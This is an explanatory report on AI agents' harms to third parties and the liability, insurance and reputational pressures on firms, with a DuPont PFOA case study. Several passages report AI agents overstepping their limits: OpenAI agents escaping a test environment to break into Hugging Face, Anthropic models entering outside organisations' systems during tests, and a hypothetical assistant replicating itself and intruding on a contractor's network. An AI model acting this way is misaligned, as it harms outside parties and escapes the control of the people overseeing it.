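If the company expects to pay $4,000 for a harm of $2,000, perhaps because it fears a scandal, it becomes too cautious and leaves some probable thieves off the list. Benefits to outsiders also matter, as the last row shows. If each correct listing saved other firms $9,800, the company's threshold of 17 per cent would also be right for society, but only by coincidence.

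A firm has little reason to find out how often its agent's listings are false or how much the false ones harm the people listed, but it would need to know both to place the agent in this table.

### A model of how widely firms deploy AI

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* applies similar reasoning to a different decision: how widely to deploy AI when hackers might break into it. The firm chooses its level of deployment, α, and its spending on security, d, to maximise

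(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first two terms are the value of using AI, which rises with the AI's capability (θ) and the organisation's readiness (μ), minus the growing cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability of a breach, and λαθ is the firm's loss if one occurs. The parameter λ is high when the firm is bad at containing breaches or faces heavy liability for them. The model assumes that firms give more capable AI wider access to their systems, so a breach of that AI does more damage.

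When λθ is greater than 1, the firm's best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). If each dollar the firm loses in a breach also costs outsiders e dollars, a planner who counted everyone's losses would solve the same problem with (1 + e)λ in place of λ.

The paper illustrates this with θ and μ both set to 2. For financial firms it sets λ at 1.25, because their average breach costs about 1.25 times the global average. Such a firm would choose a deployment level of 4 if there were no risk of a breach. The risk to the firm itself cuts that by more than half, to 1.84. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does (e = 1), the planner would choose about 0.53 and spend roughly twice as much as the firm on security for each unit of deployment. A regulator that could limit deployment but not control security spending would choose 0.26, to make up for the firm's weaker security.

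Proposition 8 generalises this ordering. Whenever e is above zero, the firm deploys at least as much AI as the planner would, and the planner at least as much as the regulator. The proposition also shows that losses to outsiders widen the range of cases in which a more capable model should lead to less deployment. In the financial example, a slight improvement in capability would lead the firm to use more AI and the planner to use less.

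The proof follows from the model's assumptions and does not establish how large the problem is. The paper assumes values of e, from 0.3 for retail to 1.5 for healthcare. It also leaves benefits to outsiders out of the planner's calculation. If customers gained a great deal from a firm's AI without paying for it, the firm might deploy too little. Because the model ties outsiders' losses to the firm's own, it suits data breaches better than blocklist entries. With the blocklist figures, 1 + e would be 2,000/40 = 50, so e would be 49, far above the range the paper considers. The model also offers little guidance on which individual actions a policy engine should block.

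### DuPont's decision in 1984

Measuring the gap in a real case requires knowing what the firm knew at the time, what the harm cost, and what the firm eventually paid. Firms seldom reveal all this, but lawsuits forced the chemical company DuPont to disclose thousands of internal documents. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used these documents to reconstruct one of the company's decisions.

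DuPont made Teflon, the non-stick coating, using a chemical called PFOA, and its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, ground and water from 1951 to 2013. By the early 1980s, the company's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. In 1981, DuPont monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby. Later, employees quietly collected tap water from nearby homes and public fountains and found PFOA in it.

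In May 1984, the heads of DuPont's business units met to discuss the results. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to reduce the pollution, or keep using it without the equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they chose to continue without the equipment. The company later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimated the costs and benefits in 1984 dollars. Giving up PFOA would have put about $1.1 billion of profit at risk. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. They estimated that polluting without it would cause $369 million of harm. This figure is deliberately low, covering only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts and leaving out environmental damage. The incinerator was therefore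 well worth building for society, since it would have cost about a twentieth of the harm.

DuPont eventually paid a little over $1.1 billion in settlements, fines, research and medical monitoring, but it paid almost none of this before 2005 and the largest amount, $670 million, in 2017. Discounted to 1984 at 9.8 per cent a year, the payments were worth only about $100 million. For shareholders, the incinerator would therefore pay for itself only if the chance of being caught and punished was more than 18.8/100, or about 19 per cent. If the chance was lower, a manager who cared only about shareholders' money would choose to pollute.

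Shapira and Zingales summarise the effect of delay by saying that a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth $100 million in 1984. At a discount rate of 9.8 per cent, a single payment of $1 billion after 33 years would have been worth only about $46 million in 1984. Their figure is higher because DuPont paid about two-fifths of the money in 2005.

The company treated its own workers differently, moving women away from the chemical and setting strict limits on employees' exposure. Executives at the 1984 meeting were assured that exposure was below those limits, but the memo recording the meeting contains no equivalent limit for people in the surrounding towns. This fits the distinction between second and third parties. DuPont knew who its workers were and had to deal with them every day, while the neighbours were unaware that they were drinking PFOA.

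### Why lawsuits, regulation and reputation failed together

A firm that escapes one kind of punishment may still face another. A captured regulator cannot stop a private lawsuit, and bad publicity can arrive long before a verdict. In DuPont's case, regulation, lawsuits and publicity all failed for decades, largely because they depended on information that the company controlled.

People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. In 1991, DuPont refused its scientists money for a further study, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". One of its lawyers ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. The first lawsuit came from a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Even after news of the pollution began to spread in the early 2000s, motions, appeals and internal investigations helped delay the largest payment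 for about 16 years.

The Environmental Protection Agency had the same difficulty. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies could keep using existing chemicals unless the agency had evidence of a substantial risk, and in practice most of that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names, which made the reports harder to connect. When tests near the plant exceeded the company's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, a new guideline of 150 parts per billion replaced it. DuPont also hired former regulators to deal with their old agencies.

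By the time journalists took an interest in 2003, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage for the executives who had sent or received the key documents and found that only the chief medical officer had been publicly linked to the scandal. A later chief executive, Chad Holliday, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, and both companies cited his commitment to sustainability. Local newspapers depended on DuPont's advertising, and neighbours shunned the farmers who sued, because the company was the area's biggest employer.

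### How far to trust the DuPont calculation

The comparison between the cost of the incinerator and the harm is convincing, because the cost comes from the company's own memo and the estimate of harm could be several times too high without changing the conclusion. The claim that polluting made financial sense for DuPont is less certain, because it depends on how likely the executives thought they were to be caught, which nobody recorded.

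Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont's chance of being punished was well below 19 per cent because it depended on four unlikely events. The farmers found a skilled lawyer through a family connection. Company insiders wrote frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers spent settlement money on a large health study, which linked PFOA to disease. If each event had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 per cent.

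This argument has a weakness, because almost any historical event looks improbable if we multiply the chances of each step that led to it. DuPont could also have been caught in other ways, such as through a whistleblower or a different lawsuit, and its executives should have added up the chances of all of them. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered an amnesty to companies that had failed to report chemical risks. The amnesty brought in 11,000 reports, four times as many as the agency had received in the previous 15 years. Many companies had been hiding risks without being caught, but we can't infer from this how likely a company was to face a billion-dollar bill.

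It is also unclear whether the executives made such a calculation. The memo from the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out important findings, and that insiders had called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But they date that phrase to the 1980s in one passage and to the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the phrase is weak evidence of what anyone expected in 1984. Some executives may have been badly informed about the danger rather than willing to poison their neighbours for money.

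The 19 per cent threshold is sensitive to other assumptions too:

- It leaves out reputation. If the executives had feared a loss of reputation worth another $100 million in 1984 dollars, the threshold would have fallen to about 9 per cent.
- It assumes that the incinerator would have prevented every later payment. DuPont had already been polluting for 33 years, so victims might have sued anyway. If the incinerator had prevented only half the payments, the threshold would have risen to about 38 per cent.
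- It uses an interest rate of 9.8 per cent, while the article's appendix gives a government bond rate of 13.5 per cent at the time of the meeting. Using the higher rate throughout would raise the threshold to a little over 25 per cent.

Two of these changes would make pollution look more attractive to shareholders, and one would make it look less attractive. The conclusion that polluting could have paid seems reasonable, but 19 per cent is a rough estimate.

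Finally, DuPont is only one firm, so the case cannot show how often firms behave this way, and Shapira and Zingales do not claim that it does. They chose DuPont because it was rich, respected and careful of its reputation, and so seemed unlikely to act as it did. That makes it a good test of the theory that such firms police themselves, and the theory failed.

### The view that good conduct pays

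Many people in business and economics believe that a firm's interests and the public's mostly coincide. On this view, companies that treat society well find it easier to attract staff, keep customers and raise money, and companies that do harm eventually suffer for it. Shapira and Zingales associate the view with Alex Edmans's book *Grow the Pie* (2020). They also cite a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, in which 47 per cent said that maximising profit does not create significant costs for outsiders and 30 per cent said that it does.

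Parts of the DuPont story support this view. The company did protect its employees. After an employee of its supplier, 3M, reported concerns to the regulator, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOA, although DuPont responded by making the chemical itself. The incinerator was cheap enough that a moderate increase in the expected penalty would have justified it. Shapira and Zingales calculate that the same penalties, imposed ten years sooner, would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and that a 7.4 per cent chance of being caught would then have made the incinerator financially worthwhile.

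They expect reputation to deter firms when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, and to fail when it is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. For reputation to work, someone must also discover the harm, spread the news and be believed, and enough customers, workers or investors must care. Lawsuits, regulators and the press work best when they reinforce each other. After the farmers' lawyer published DuPont's documents, reporters used them, the coverage attracted regulators, and more victims came forward.

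By these standards, the woman on the blocklist is better placed than DuPont's neighbours. Her bank account closes within weeks, she knows something has gone wrong, and her loss is large enough to be worth a complaint. Her main difficulty is finding out which company listed her and why. If the blocklist's operator had to tell her, the payments company's expected loss would rise, and it might decide that the $5 check was worth the money.

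When millions of applicants each lose ten minutes to an extra document check, the harm is dispersed and hard to trace, like the harm to DuPont's neighbours. A policy engine can log every entry, so the payments company might have the records to connect the delay to its careless entries. But the company decides what to log and who may see it, and it would have the same financial reason as DuPont not to investigate.

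## What lawsuits and insurance make a firm count

A lawsuit is the main way for someone who has no dealings with a firm to make it pay for harm. The victim must find out whose agent hurt her, choose whom to sue, and prove fault, a defect or intent. She must then show that the agent's action caused a loss the law recognises, and collect the money. A firm that bases its runtime policies on its own expected losses can ignore any type of harm for which claims reliably fail at one of these five stages. If each stage stopped 40 per cent of the claims that reached it, only about 8 per cent of victims would receive anything.

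### Finding out whose agent it was

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which of the rest decided to do this. There is nobody to sue until someone ties the act to a person or company.

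Some victims don't know that anything has happened. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert, reports that two of the three had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Those two learned of it because Anthropic reviewed its own records.

The woman on the blocklist is in a better position because the entry names her. British data protection law entitles her to ask the list's operator for her file, including any available information about who supplied it, although the operator may withhold some details if releasing them would hinder crime prevention. The applicants who each lose ten minutes to an extra document check have no such file to request, so their claim usually fails at this point.

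Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI but owned by identifiable people. Everything the company did would carry a digital certificate. They expect firms would not adopt this form widely unless the law required it. It would help most with agents that operate on the open internet. The blocklist's operator already knows which company made the entry, and the woman only needs the operator to tell her.

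### Suing the developer or the deployer

Agency law covers people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American definition, in which a principal agrees that an agent may act on the principal's behalf and under its control. If an AI agent orders goods for a deployer, agency law helps the seller hold the deployer to the order. It is less help to the woman, who never dealt with the agent.

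She would rely instead on vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit at work. But this requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software has no duties to breach because it is not a legal person. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore argue that the law must place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer.

Desai and Riedl doubt that rules for human agents will transfer well to AI agents. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, and they suggest training AI agents in the duty of loyalty that human agents owe their principals. This would protect deployers from agents that serve someone else's interests, but it would not help the woman, because the fraud agent was loyal to the payments company when it listed her.

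Courts have so far rarely accepted firms' attempts to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The passenger was a customer, so the case did not address what a firm owes to people who are not its customers.

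A German ruling of June 2026 may matter more to them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Users' ability to check the answers themselves did not excuse Google, because the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". If British courts reasoned the same way, the payments company could not defend its entry by arguing that banks should have checked it. Similarly, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

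Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he argues, firms would have a reason to replace careful employees with software, because they would not have to pay for its mistakes.

Product liability claims target the developer instead. A manufacturer can owe compensation to anyone its defective product injures, including bystanders. American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, complains in a summary of its model legislation. Some courts have begun to treat it as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

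### How contracts move the loss

A contract between the developer and the deployer cannot take away an outsider's right to sue, since the outsider never signed it, but it does determine how much each firm ends up paying. Suppose a court orders the deployer to pay outsiders $1 million, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or $50,000. The deployer bears at least $950,000, even if a flaw in the model caused all the harm.

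The lawyer Ilia Kolochenko expects deployers to lose most such disputes. In The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, he warns that a company is fully liable for a security tool built on someone else's model, and that vendors' disclaimers tend to hold up. The Future of Life Institute objects that this puts the cost on small firms that have little ability to test or repair the model.

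The objection is strong when only the developer could have prevented the harm, for instance if the model invented a match between the thief and the woman. It is much weaker in the blocklist case as described, where the match was real and the payments company decided not to require a check of when she moved in. If the contract leaves the cost with the payments company, the firm that bears it is also the one that can require that check.

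### Proving fault, a defect or intent

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty and failed to take reasonable care, so she gets nothing when a careful firm still does harm. In the earlier example, 15 of every 100 people listed are innocent even if the payments company runs the tenancy check. If a court held that reasonable care required only the check, those 15 would have no claim in negligence, and the company would have no reason to list fewer people. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk agents pose to third parties.

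Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to Humanoid Liability, a website on AI law, defendants can still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that the victim was partly to blame, or that they took ordinary care. The section would do little to weaken the payments company's case, because its best defence is that it took ordinary care.

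The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes a producer liable, without proof of fault, if its product is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Darapaneni and colleagues note that it also covers defects that arise because a system keeps learning after its release. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, so the directive will apply to some deployers too. A contract cannot limit what a producer owes to the injured person.

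Hacking law sets a harder test because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute, mostly requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. In August 2026 Cohen and colleagues wrote that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They argue that a provision on reckless damage could apply to a firm that disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet, since the firm may have recklessly disregarded a known risk.

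That argument has a gap, because the provision applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage. A firm that tried to confine its agents to a test environment can reply that it never intended them to access anyone's computer. Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across university and military computers. But Morris intended his program to enter other people's computers and misjudged only how fast it would spread.

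The Act lets victims sue for damages, but not over the negligent design of software. A careless developer can therefore escape a claim that a malicious one would face. Neither provision applies to the blocklist, because the agent had permission to write to it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to weaken a safeguard, the reasons for it and who approved it, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. This is sensible advice, and writing the analysis may lead some firms to keep the safeguard. But a firm can also reduce its own expected loss by documenting a risk that outsiders bear and then accepting it.

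### Losses the law leaves out

Even if a victim proves fault, the law may not compensate her kind of loss. Courts in Britain and the United States are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence cases for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to a person or damage to property.

The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) show how much this can exclude. A huge leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. California's Supreme Court ruled that the businesses could not recover their lost income in negligence, partly because almost any harm to a community causes financial losses that spread outwards, and judges would struggle to set a fair limit on who could recover.

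The same problem arises with agents, which mostly handle money, data and messages. If an agent wrongly freezes a supplier's account and the supplier's customers lose sales, those customers probably have no claim in negligence. The woman's closed account and refused insurance are also largely economic losses.

The EU directive would not fill this gap. It compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. The woman could claim if the listing made her clinically ill, but not for being unable to get a bank account. A company whose servers an agent had broken into could not claim under the directive.

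Other laws do cover her. In Britain, she could seek compensation for inaccurate personal data, including for any distress it caused, and might sue for defamation if the entry seriously harmed her reputation. The payments company could defend against the defamation claim by showing that it had a legitimate reason to warn other firms and acted without malice.

In the American case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people sued a credit-reporting company that had wrongly marked them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched names on a government list. The company had not compared even their dates of birth. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. An award of that size would persuade a firm to add a second check to its policy engine. The award arose because a statute on credit reports sets damages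 of $100 to $1,000 for each deliberate or reckless violation, so victims need not prove exactly what they lost. But the statute places its strictest duties on companies that compile reports, so a similar claim would be easier to bring against the blocklist's operator than against the payments company.

The Supreme Court also ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages, because the remaining 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm. Claims over diffuse harm face a similar obstacle in Britain. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court stopped a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked, because the claim did not show what each of them had suffered. Collecting that evidence for each person would cost far more than most of them could win.

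### Proving cause and collecting the money

The payments company could argue that the bank closed the woman's account and could have investigated first. Courts ask whether a later decision like this was foreseeable or so unexpected that it broke the chain of causation. The defence is rather weak here because a blocklist exists so that firms will act on it.

Causation is harder to establish when the chain from developer to harm is longer. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), agents weaken both links that courts usually rely on: the connection between an action and a human decision, and the developer's ability to foresee how people will use its product. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that this should not always excuse the developer. If a developer builds a system that hides what its sub-agents do, the user's failure to stop them is a foreseeable result of that design. A user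 who maliciously instructs an agent to do harm may break the causal chain, although a developer who made such misuse easy might still share the blame.

The evidence is usually in the defendant's logs. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts should not treat missing records as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled what the system recorded. The EU directive partly does this. If a claimant makes a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant withholds it, the court presumes that the product was defective. That gives a firm less to gain from keeping poor records, though only for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

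A victim who wins a lawsuit still has to collect the damages. A start-up may be unable to pay, as the theory of limited assets predicts, and a large company can delay payment for years by appealing.

### The suits against OpenAI

The most prominent current cases concern OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several of the usual obstacles are absent. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own, and it both developed and deployed them. Hugging Face could also afford lawyers.

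Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The Next Web reported that the two companies spent the two weeks after the attack praising each other. A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI instead, in a California court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes an interview in which the nonprofit's founder gave Hugging Face's inaction as a reason for suing. An identified victim may choose not to sue because it values good relations with a powerful firm more than compensation. That lowers the firm's expected loss, as does a failure to trace the agent.

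The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, and cites section 1714.46 to prevent the company from blaming the agents. To sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, the group must show an injury of its own. It points to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. But the suit asks for court orders and legal fees, not damages, so a victory would not make OpenAI pay for what Hugging Face lost. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

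California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and of obstructing the state's investigation. It argues that people who use the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. Such a cost is an externality, and private lawsuits rarely address it because no individual would sue over a slightly larger security bill.

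Part of the claim rests on public nuisance, a doctrine for harms that affect a whole community even if each person suffers only a little. The state can ask a court to end the nuisance without proving what each person lost. This makes it one of the few doctrines suited to diffuse harm, but an official must be willing to bring the case.

The financial threat is hard to estimate. California seeks $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The penalty would be about $1.75 million if each of the roughly 700 agents involved counted as one violation, or about $42.5 million if each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the attack did. Either sum would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. An order restricting how it tests models could cost it far more by delaying new models.

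### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration wants to rely on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

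There are good arguments for relying on liability law. Lawmakers cannot list in advance every harm an agent might do, but a court can judge a new kind of accident after it happens. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that negligence and product liability already provide the basic tools for AI and need to be adapted more than replaced. Liability also lets firms choose their own precautions, and firms often know more about their agents than regulators do.

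Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. The agent cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, and its developer and deployer may have taken reasonable care and intended no crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

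Weil's objection is more persuasive when the harm falls on third parties. Relying on liability works only if someone is liable, and that is least certain when no one is clearly at fault for an accident or when the loss is purely financial.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap, but none is law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover operators and developers of agents, under conditions set out in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes a third proposal, the draft SAFE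 AI Act. The older AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, counts financial and reputational harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* explains.

| Proposal | Who would pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage, and developers who know or should know that their agent can hack but lack reasonable safeguards | Damage and losses from hacking, with criminal penalties as well |
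| CLAIM Act draft | Developers, even if they took reasonable care | Harm that their agents do to third parties |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Property damage, physical injury, psychological anguish, and financial or reputational harm |

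The Hawley–Murphy bill would do the most for victims like Hugging Face, but it covers only hacking, and liability still depends on knowledge or carelessness. The CLAIM Act draft goes further by removing reasonable care as a defense, which addresses much of Weil's objection.

As described, none of the four clearly puts the cost of the blocklist entry on the payments company. The entry involved no hacking. The CLAIM and SAFE AI drafts target developers, and the listing was not a malfunction, since the deployer had told its agent to list suspects. The AI LEAD Act would recognise the woman's kind of loss, but the payments company neither modified the system nor obviously misused it. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent. The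 escapes of 2026 have led lawmakers to focus much more on agents that disobey their owners than on firms whose agents obey a careless policy.

### What an insurer has reason to ask for

Firms buy insurance against many of these claims, so the insurer's view of risk can also shape a runtime policy. An insurer bases its price on what its client may have to pay rather than the public's possible losses.

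Suppose the payments company makes 1,000 false entries a year in 5,000 cases. As before, each costs its victim $2,000, of which the company expects to pay $40. The harm totals $2 million, and expected claims total $40,000. An insurer that adds a quarter for its own costs would charge $50,000. The tenancy check would reduce expected claims by a quarter, or $10,000, but it would cost $25,000 at $5 a case, so the insurer has no more reason than the company to want it.

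Insurance can even weaken a company's incentive to prevent harm. If the premium stays at $50,000 whatever the company does, a check that costs $1 a case no longer saves it any money. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can restore the incentive by charging careful clients less or by having clients pay part of each claim, but it must be able to tell which clients are careful.

Scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate the firms they cover. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can act as private regulators because they gather data on accidents, inspect their clients and reward precautions. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, reply that enthusiasts have greatly overstated this role. If an insurer spends money learning which precautions work, its competitors may copy the findings for free.

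The evidence supports each side in different markets. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 per cent after one American state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to turn to private insurers. Unlike the public fund, the insurers charged more for riskier tanks. By contrast, Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that insurers who cover company directors against lawsuits did almost nothing to monitor how those companies were run.

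Insuring an agent currently looks more like insuring a director than a fuel tank. A tank's age and construction predict leaks fairly well, and a leak leaves physical evidence. Insurers have few past claims involving agents to learn from, and a new model can make old data misleading. Policy engines might eventually change this, because insurers could use their logs to see what each agent did and which rules applied.

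Some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by withdrawing cover for AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance. This insurance usually covers injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, including libel. One version of the exclusion removes cover only for those other wrongs, so a company that relied on its general policy to pay a defamation claim over an AI-written blocklist entry could be uninsured. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further and drafted an "absolute" exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI, which applies to several kinds of professional and management cover.

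Exclusions affect rich and poor firms differently. A large payments company that loses its cover must pay claims itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent them. A start-up with few assets may carry on uninsured and go bankrupt if something goes wrong, and its victims then can't collect from an insurer either.

Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for firms whose AI tools perform badly, including the cost of claims by customers and other third parties. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. One of the standard's six areas is harm to society, mainly from cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. By refusing to cover agents that fail such an audit, an insurer could push deployers to improve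 their policies on agents before any lawsuit, and might protect some outsiders who would never have sued.

The conditions for a payout matter too. Armilla's early policies paid only if a tool's performance fell below its original level, for instance if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. A fraud agent that had wrongly accused one person in five at a steady rate from its first day would not have triggered a payout, because its performance had not declined.

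## What fear for its reputation makes a firm count

Liability insurance pays claims, but it does not bring back customers who leave after a scandal. A firm may therefore try to prevent harm that it never expects to pay for in court. How much care it takes depends on who would be hurt, because studies of share prices have found large reputational losses when firms wrong their customers or investors, and little or none when they wrong strangers.

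### Why a stranger's injury may cost nothing

A good reputation is worth money to a firm because others deal with it on better terms. If a bank sells some customers unsuitable investments, other customers learn that it might cheat them too. Some leave, and lenders may charge the bank higher interest. The reputational penalty is the money the bank loses as a result.

When a firm harms strangers, the terms on which others do business with it may not change. Karpoff and Lott distinguished this kind of harm from harm to the people a firm does business with in a 1993 study of corporate fraud. When the payments company wrongly lists the tenant, its customers can still pay for things as quickly and cheaply as before. They may disapprove of what happened to her, but their disapproval costs the company nothing unless they act on it.

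Customers have a selfish reason to act if they learn something about their own risk from the news. Someone who reads that the fraud agent accused an innocent tenant may wonder whether it will accuse him next. So under the theory, harm to strangers can still cost the firm something, but less than the same harm to customers.

### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the penalty with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then compare this with what the shares did when the bad news came out:

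abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and α is their average daily drift. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's value gives the total loss. Subtracting fines and compensation from that loss gives the reputational penalty.

Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, α is 0 and β is 1. On the day a regulator announces a penalty, the market rises by 1 per cent and the company's shares fall by 3 per cent. The abnormal return is −4 per cent, a loss of $40 million. If the company must pay $10 million in fines and compensation, the remaining $30 million is the reputational penalty.

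The method works only if the news surprises investors and nothing else moves the share price at the same time. American cases often don't meet these conditions because news of an investigation comes out in stages, sometimes over several years, and private lawsuits may follow. This makes it hard to know which day to measure or how much investors expected the company to pay.

### British firms and their regulators

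*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) avoids much of this difficulty by studying British cases. During the period it covers, the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after completing the investigation and setting the penalty. Investors rarely sued afterwards, so the market could learn the firm's full legal cost from a single announcement.

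They started with 341 announcements made between 2001 and January 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases with leaks, uncertain compensation, a change of ownership or other news about the company, which left 40. They estimated each company's normal returns over the preceding year or so and measured the abnormal return over three days, from the day before the announcement to the day after.

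In 26 cases the victims were customers or investors. Ten of these involved mis-selling, for example of investments tied to mortgages, and six involved companies that were late to disclose important news to the market. The other 14 cases harmed third parties. Seven were failures to report transactions properly, and four were weak controls on money laundering. In another case, Deutsche Bank traded shares of the truck maker Scania in a way that moved their price.

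| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
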